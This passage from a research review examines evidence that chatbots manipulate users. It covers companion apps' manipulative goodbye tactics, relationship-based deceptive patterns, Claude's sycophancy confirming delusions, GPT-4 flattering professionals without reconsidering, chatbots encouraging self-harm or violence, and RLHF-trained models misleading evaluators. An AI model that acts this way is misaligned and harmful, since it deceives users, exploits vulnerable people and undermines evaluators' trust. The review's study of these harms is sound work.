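A simulated user can be easier or harder to persuade than a person. In PersuSafety, GPT-4o plays the target and signals whether it accepts a request. It loses no money if it falls for a scam, and its tendency to agree could make it accept too readily. A model told to play someone anxious or gullible may act out a stereotype. Real people can become bored or suspicious, or ask a friend.

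Automated judges look for signs of manipulation in the text, so they can miss a tactic that looks harmless, as the screening model did when the chatbot discouraged people from booking. They may also be biased towards similar models. In DarkBench, Google's Gemini found less favouritism in Gemini's replies than the other two judges did. Using several judges reduces this bias, but even if they all agreed about a reply, that would not show how it affects a reader.

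Researchers could test whether training on ratings makes a model better at manipulating people by randomly assigning volunteers to a version of the model from before or after that training and giving them low-stakes questions with known answers. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others that comes close to this experiment. It found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead evaluators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

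## Records of real conversations and case reports

Records from outside the laboratory can show how chatbots treat their actual users and what happens to those users afterwards. But because nobody assigned people to the chatbots at random, it is usually hard to tell what the chatbot caused.

### When a user says goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. Users often announce that they are about to leave, which gives the app an opportunity to prolong the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections of real chats, and more often in longer conversations.

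The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Real users did not type these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies by tactic.

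The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The paper's main figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and the average across all six is 31%.

These rates depend on a broad definition of manipulation, which includes replies a friend might also give, such as "You're leaving already?" Some of the neediness may also come from the characters. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and many of the popular characters on Character.AI are written by users. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies result from the companies' instructions, from training or from something else.

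To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the results and how often each tactic appeared in the apps. The frequencies add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

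| Chatbot's response to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that it has not had an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
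| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Says an ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the multiple is so high because people who got an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. For someone who said goodbye once a day, that would add up to about eight hours a year if the tactic never stopped working. Participants were also leaving because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who had their own reasons to leave.

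People who were told there was "one more thing" stayed mainly out of curiosity, judging by their ratings of how they felt. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers randomised the chatbot's replies but not people's feelings, so these explanations are less certain than the effects themselves. But they fit Akbulut and colleagues' finding that people changed their minds less when a chatbot appealed to guilt.

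The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been more than enough. This fits Reeves and Nass's argument that people are polite to computers. Their politeness gave the chatbot another chance to keep them talking.

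Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The tactic therefore needs little rapport, though the experiment did not test users who have talked to a companion for months. In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges, and they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The begging and the grabbed arm also made them much more inclined to abandon the app. The promise of one more thing did not, so a company that tracked only usage and cancellations would have reason to keep using it.

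### The impulse to look after a relationship

A goodbye is only one of the moments at which a chatbot can exploit social habits. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. The examples come from interviews, diaries and chat excerpts from people in romantic relationships with an AI, from the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and from a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI. They fall into seven patterns:

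- starting quarrels that the user will want to settle
- drawing the user away from other people
- creating false intimacy
- ending each answer with an offer to continue
- asking the user to take care of the chatbot
- validating the user excessively
- making the user doubt their own judgment

One user said that arguing with a companion chatbot quickly used up the free messages, after which the app required payment. Another sometimes pressed "regenerate" to replace a clingy reply, but then felt bad for ignoring what the chatbot had said. Both reactions make sense between people, because repairing a quarrel or comforting someone preserves a real relationship.

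Friends become close when one takes a risk by confiding something and the other accepts it. False intimacy imitates this exchange. A chatbot can treat an ordinary remark as a brave confession, then promise never to judge the user for it. In Moon's experiments, people revealed more about themselves when a computer first disclosed information about itself.

The position paper by Hiniker and colleagues doesn't estimate how common any pattern is, and some of its examples are ambiguous. It counts "I'm here" and an offer to listen as steps towards isolating someone, though a good friend might say the same. A chatbot that offered to help persuade a user's parents to leave town is a clearer case. The Character.AI examples seem to come from the researcher's tests, so they show what the chatbot can say, not how often young people hear it.

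The definition also implies a commercial purpose, which researchers can't establish from the transcripts. A romantic companion chatbot may act jealous because its training text contains many jealous lovers. Hiniker and colleagues accept that such patterns could emerge as by-products of training, but they expect companies that reward chatbots for holding people's attention to reinforce them.

### A week of conversations with Claude

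Companies that run chatbots have far larger records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call situational disempowerment in a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

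Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her position, and she might submit it because she is short of time.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of similar conversations instead of the conversations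 themselves.

Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was even rarer. Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and below 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

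Claude's potential distortion of users' beliefs came mostly from sycophantic agreement and usually grew during the conversation. Claude seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Claude treated everyday events such as technical glitches as proof, and the users then added further suspicions. In another group, Claude told people that their partners were toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side of the story. The same gap in information made sycophantic advice harmful in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

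Some users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote or coached and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because many people never return to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out. The figures may also include false positives, because a model given only a transcript cannot verify whether a user really has a stalker.

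These figures don't measure how often manipulation occurs. Confirming a user's delusion comes close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because it misrepresents reality. But an AI that writes a message for a user to send to her boyfriend, at her request, doesn't necessarily exploit any bias. The study counts such requests because the user is handing over a decision that depends on her values.

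The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whichever kind of distortion was involved. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously. Approval was well below average when users had done something they regretted, but above average when they seemed to have acted on false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the distortion.

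This supports the assumption in Williams and colleagues' simulations that harmful replies can earn approval. It does not show that each user would have disliked a better reply, because nobody saw an alternative. The researchers also tested a preference model, which Anthropic uses in training to predict how good a reply is, by having it choose among Claude's answers to 360 difficult prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not reduce the share of disempowering ones or increase it much.

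Among conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Newer models may have contributed. Different people may also have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

They also estimate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. They doubt their own assumption that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users, but the estimate still shows why a company cannot dismiss a rate below one in a thousand.

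### Professionals who questioned an answer

Asking a chatbot to check its own answers may not protect people much from bad advice. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified how GPT-4 responded when consultants asked it to justify or correct its answers.

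At first the AI gave more statistics to support its conclusion. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort, but did not change its position. If they still objected, it combined claims about its own credibility with more arguments and friendlier language. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

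GPT-4 flattered people without changing its answer. This could mislead a professional who takes a model's apology as a sign that it has reconsidered.

But an honest adviser would also give more evidence when asked, so the extra statistics are manipulative only if they mislead. Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, but gives no figure for how often consultants accepted a wrong one and describes no comparison group that checked the answers elsewhere. The researchers blame a design that favours engagement, but the transcripts alone cannot establish that cause. Anthropic's trial with analysts is better evidence that one-sided advice changes professional decisions, because the side the advice favoured was chosen at random.

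Even so, the study supports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat. Another reply from the same model may only restate the first one more persuasively, without the independent evidence that a second source gives.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

The most worrying reports concern people who developed delusions, beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence, during long conversations with a chatbot. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 such people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a public appeal, and others came through a support group or journalists.

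About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether AI is sentient. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories. When the researchers checked a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it described itself as sentient or as having feelings. A typical reply rephrased what the user had said, called it unique and suggested that it could change a field. Most of the messages whose model the researchers could identify came from GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the most sycophantic version of that model in April 2025.

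The volunteers came forward because they or their families believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. Someone who had equally strange conversations but came to no harm would have had little reason to take part.

There was also no comparison group. To connect sycophancy with delusions, researchers would need to label the logs of similar heavy users who stayed well. If 70% of the chatbot's messages to those users were also sycophantic, sycophancy alone could not explain why only some people became deluded. This may well be the case, because the label covers ordinary habits such as summarising what the user said.

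Cause and effect could also run in either direction. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked for longer and invited affection. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but could not adjust for how attached the person already was.

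The chatbots' responses to people in crisis are easier to interpret, because encouraging self-harm is wrong whatever the person would have done otherwise. The researchers read and confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or mentioned sources of help in 56.4%, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The paper also gives 17% for encouraging violence in one place, apparently by mistake. All these messages came from at most 19 people, so the percentages could be very different in another group.

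Experiments could not have produced this evidence, partly for ethical reasons and partly because a trial would probably be too small to reveal a rare reaction. If a chatbot caused delusions in one user in 10,000 each month, the expected number of cases in a four-week trial with 2,000 people would be 0.2, so the trial would most likely find none. The month-long trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues therefore cannot rule out such harm.

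The logs can also help developers test their models. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chats do not cover the long conversations and emotional situations in which vulnerable people run into trouble. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Sharing records of similar users who stayed well would also provide the missing comparison group.

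### Clinical reports and earlier illness

*AI-associated psychosis* means the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in connection with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most of what is known about it comes from news stories and reports of individual patients. These patients usually have delusions but not hallucinations or disordered thought, so some researchers prefer the name "AI-associated delusions".

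Larger collections exist but are hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey reports, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others. About a third mentioned earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. A new mental illness was suspected in 44.9%. Delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and in 49% of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

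Users and relatives gave very different accounts. The share of reports mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points, and the share mentioning a first episode of mental illness by 27. Someone who is ill may not notice their own withdrawal, while a relative may blame the chatbot for a change that started earlier. The two groups may also have been describing different kinds of cases.

Detailed case reports often reveal other possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis. His new delusions followed long hours of using AI for work, but he was also taking hormones or anabolic supplements and hardly sleeping. It also lists a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum who had no psychiatric history but was severely short of sleep and sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, about one every two minutes. Sleeplessness can be a symptom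 of mania and can also help trigger it. A chatbot that is available all night may contribute to the sleeplessness, or may simply be there when someone already can't sleep.

A chatbot might create a delusion in someone who was well, worsen an existing one, or become the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Machines were the subject of delusions long before chatbots existed. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Unlike that imaginary machine, a chatbot can answer and agree, so it can harm people who were already ill by making their illness worse. But because some users were already ill, counting ill users overstates how many people chatbots have made ill.

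The same problem affects OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT, which *An Echo Chamber of One* also reports. In 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT. If one adult in 2,000 developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, there would still be 400,000 new cases a year among 800 million users. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT to find out whether it adds to that number.

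### Lawsuits over suicides

Families have made the most serious claims in lawsuits. A complaint presents one side's case before a court has tested the evidence, and suicide rarely has a single cause. In the best-known case against Character.AI, the family of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, alleges that he killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a television character. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, which leaves undecided whether the chatbot caused his death. Moore and colleagues report that Character.AI has stopped offering open-ended role-play to users under 18.

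The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam began using the chatbot for schoolwork and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him instructions. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he had broken its terms of use. The company also claims he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11 and that he had asked people for help without getting it. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

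Even if OpenAI is right about his earlier thoughts, ChatGPT could still have made things worse, because someone already at risk may be more susceptible to a harmful reply. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively from his conversations, but the logs it submitted are sealed, so outsiders can't judge whether the excerpts are representative.

Seven more suits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of causing dependency, delusions and suicides. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reported a further claim in June 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describe what appears to be the same case, in which a Canadian mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

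On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs in two of them allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT only occasionally until January, when he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. They allege that over three months it led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about death.

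The family also alleges that ChatGPT warned nobody after he asked it directly about ending his life, 23 days before he died. Not alerting his parents would be a failure to protect the boy, and a court could hold OpenAI responsible for it without finding that ChatGPT had manipulated him. Leading him towards despair over three months would instead be a harmful influence, and perhaps manipulation.
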